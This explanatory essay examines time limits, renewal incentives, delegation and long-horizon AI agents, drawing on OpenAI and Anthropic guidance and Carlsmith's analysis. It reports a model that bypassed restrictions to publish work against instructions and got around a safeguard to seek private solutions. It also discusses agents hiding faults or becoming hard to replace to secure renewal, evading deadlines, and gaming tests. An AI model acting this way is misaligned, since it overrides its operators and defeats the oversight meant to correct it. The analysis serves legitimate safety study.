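In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its models not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down an AI, and not to seek power in unauthorized ways. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules. An auditor can check a rule such as a timer by looking for actions after the latest time. Good character might cover more situations, including those where nobody thought to set a timer, but it is much harder to verify.

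### What renewal changes

Suppose the depot agent works in 15-step tasks, the same length as its training episodes, but the depot now keeps its improvements from one task to the next. An agent that cares only about the current task still won't expand the depot, because expanding would lower that task's income from 15 units to 10. But expanding in the first task would raise the income from each later task to 30 units, so over ten tasks the owners would get 280 units instead of 150.

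The owners can still expand if they make the expansion a separate task, with a reward for finishing the building work on time. But they then have to notice for themselves that expansion is worthwhile, and they may have wanted an agent to do that kind of planning.

In return, they get an agent with no reason to try to win the next task, so it gains nothing by flattering them or making itself hard to replace.

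This changes if the agent also values income from later tasks. Suppose the owners renew its contract after each task with probability $q$. Then $q$ is a discount factor per task, and the expected number of tasks is $1/(1-q)$. At $q = 0.9$ that is ten tasks, so the agent has a long horizon again even though each contract is short. On average it faces the same totals as the owners, and it expands unless someone forbids it. It would do so at any $q$ above 1/4.

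The agent can also influence $q$. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected number of tasks from 10 to 20. Good work might raise $q$, but so might leaving a fault out of a report or building a stock system that only the agent knows how to operate. If a company trained an agent by rewarding it whenever customers hired it again, the training would encourage all three.

A deadline can produce a similar motive within a single task. Suppose an agent wants a program fixed, no matter when, and has an 80% chance of fixing it before the timer runs out and a 95% chance with one more day. It then has a reason to get that day, either by asking for an extension, as OpenAI wants, or by evading the timer. If its objective gives no credit for a fix after the original deadline, the extra day is worthless to it. A timer in the instructions limits what an obedient agent does, but only a deadline in the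 objective removes the motive to carry on, and developers have much less control over an agent's objective than over its instructions.

Frequent deadlines also multiply end effects. The agent that skips upkeep on its machine in the last three steps before a fixed end would skip it 15 times over five 10-step tasks, compared with three times in one 50-step task. The owners could prevent this by inspecting the machine before they accept the work.

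### Notes, helpers and lasting effects

A new agent, or the same model with no memory of last week, depends on what the previous one left behind. An agent that cares only about its own task has no reason to write a good handover note unless the note is part of the task. The owners could test the note by having a second agent continue from it for a few steps before they approve the first agent's work. OpenAI also wants records because someone may stop the agent abruptly. When an agent plans something irreversible, it should prepare for such an interruption, for example by backing up its data, trying a dry run or documenting how to undo what it has done.

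Notes can also carry aims past the deadline. If one agent writes "keep pressing the landlord for the second warehouse", the next may take up a project that no owner approved. In OpenAI's ranking of instructions, text from an agent or a tool has no authority by default. The new agent should therefore use the note for information and take its aims from the new scope. This protection fails if an owner pastes the old note into the new instructions.

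Helpers could outlast the task in the same way as copies that each count their steps from zero. To prevent this, OpenAI requires sub-agents, their own sub-agents and any third parties to work under the same scope and obey later changes, including requests to stop. The time limit therefore has to be a single date that applies to all of them, and the budget has to be a shared total. Otherwise, ten helpers with 4,000 dollars each could spend 40,000. People are harder to include. A builder the agent hired has a contract and won't stop work because a timer ran out. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision adds that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

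Some effects of an agent's actions continue without any helper. A lease, a scheduled payment or the deletion of an archive outlasts the agent responsible for it, and stopping the agent does not reverse it. OpenAI says agents should prefer actions that are easy to undo and keep side effects in proportion to the task.

In a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that developers already expect models to take the distant future into account. They want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. No one would accept an agent that finished a short task in a way that poisoned the drinking water a century later. An objective that counts only what happens up to Friday gives no weight to either outcome.

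Carlsmith thinks people can prevent some of these harms themselves, for instance by working out the long-run effects of what a model proposes. Firm prohibitions are another option. A rule against helping with the bomb can bind an agent with a very short horizon, because the rule applies to what the agent does today.

### A model built for very long runs

In 2026 OpenAI learned how an agent can cause trouble well before any deadline. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published that July, describes an internal general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

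OpenAI then let some of its staff use the model under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction on their working environment. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the environment.

In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions and, after about an hour, got past the restrictions and published its work. Several other participants used the method before OpenAI withdrew the entry. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a safeguard blocked it, the model found a way around it and openly described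 what it was doing.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better, because OpenAI's models had been worse at this on long runs. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, not just the latest one. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

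OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. The company restored limited access and had observed no serious circumvention several weeks later. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no catch rates, and safeguards designed in response to certain incidents should do well on those incidents. The weeks without a serious case are also weaker evidence if the monitor can miss such cases.

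### Whether a time limit would have helped

The publishing incident took about an hour, well within a 24-hour limit like the one in the London example. A thirty-minute limit might have prevented it, but would also have ruled out the long work the model was meant to do.

A shorter run reduces the number of attempts an agent can make. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and about 63% in a hundred. But the same calculation applies to attempts to solve a hard mathematical problem, so a time limit reduces useful persistence as well as harmful persistence. If people renew the task after a hundred attempts and the handover note lists them all, the next agent can continue with attempt 101.

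Time limits would probably help more with forgetting. If a model loses track of its instructions on long runs, giving it a new task every few hours that restates them should keep it following them for longer. Renewing the task also gives a person a reason to look at what has happened so far. OpenAI's monitor provides a similar pause when the model's behaviour looks suspicious, whether ten minutes or three days into a task. For the incidents OpenAI described, suspicious behaviour seems a better trigger for a pause than elapsed time.

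Neither incident requires a goal that extends beyond the task. A model whose only goal was to complete its contest entry would have had the same reason to get past the restrictions. Its instructions already specified where to post the results, and it disregarded that limit. It could have disregarded a stated time limit too, unless the system running the model enforced it.

### Which work needs an agent with distant goals

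If people are to hold the long-run aim, they must be able to divide the work into pieces they can judge. Carlsmith thinks this is possible for much of the research on making AI safe. Models could write papers under fairly quick supervision by people and other AIs, run short experiments, look for bugs in a codebase or try to break a system's security. None of this seems to require especially long-term goals. He also expects the critical period for such research to be worryingly short in calendar time.

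The objection is that some of the necessary work may be both long-term and beyond human ability. Carlsmith attributes versions of this view to the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the most ambitious version, safety depends on a very large project that stops anyone from building a dangerous AI, and only a powerful AI aiming directly at distant results could carry it out.

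Carlsmith replies that people can often recognize a good plan that they could not have produced. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests the next steps and cares only about the reward it receives for each suggestion. If the person can tell good steps from bad ones, and the AI can't seize control of the reward, its best strategy is to suggest steps that actually make the money. The plan is long-term and superhuman, but the AI's own goal is short-term and not dangerous in the usual way. MONA uses the same idea by rewarding a model for steps that an overseer approves in advance.

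This is only as reliable as the person's judgement. Carlsmith adds that if the AI learns to win approval for bad plans, the result should be plans that look good but fail, not plans optimized for a takeover. That is an advantage over an AI with long-term goals, though the failed plans could still do a lot of damage.

OpenAI concluded from experience that every step in a sequence can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. An AI that cares only about its next reward has no motive to build such a sequence. But if training has produced an AI with a longer-term goal, a reviewer who approves one step at a time could miss it, so the reviewer also has to ask where the steps are heading.

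Carlsmith concedes several other points. Some tasks may be too hard even to check, and developers may not be able to produce an AI with only short-term goals. Someone could turn a powerful short-horizon AI into a long-term one fairly easily. The approach may also be less competitive than training AIs directly for long-term results, since people want things like the highest possible profit over a year.

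Dividing a project into tasks probably works best where results are easy to check. The disproof of the Erdős conjecture needed a model that could work for a long time, but mathematicians can verify a disproof as soon as it is finished. Running the depot for thirty years is harder to divide up, because the owners may not learn for a decade whether this week's work was good.

In April 2024 Michael Cohen, who had helped design the agent in the sealed room, proposed a much stricter approach in the journal *Science* with four colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argued that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, which choose plans by how well the plans serve a goal over a long period. They said tests can't show such an agent to be safe, because a capable one may recognize a test and behave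 well until it is over.

Developers have since moved towards longer and more open-ended work, with products such as OpenAI's model for very long runs and its *dots*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents that take on ongoing responsibility. Users give them goals and define what they may do on their own, and a separate check comes before they act. Neither product is necessarily what Cohen and his colleagues wanted to prohibit, because an agent can run all year on tasks that each end within a day. But the longer an agent holds the same responsibility, the less often anyone has to decide whether it should continue.
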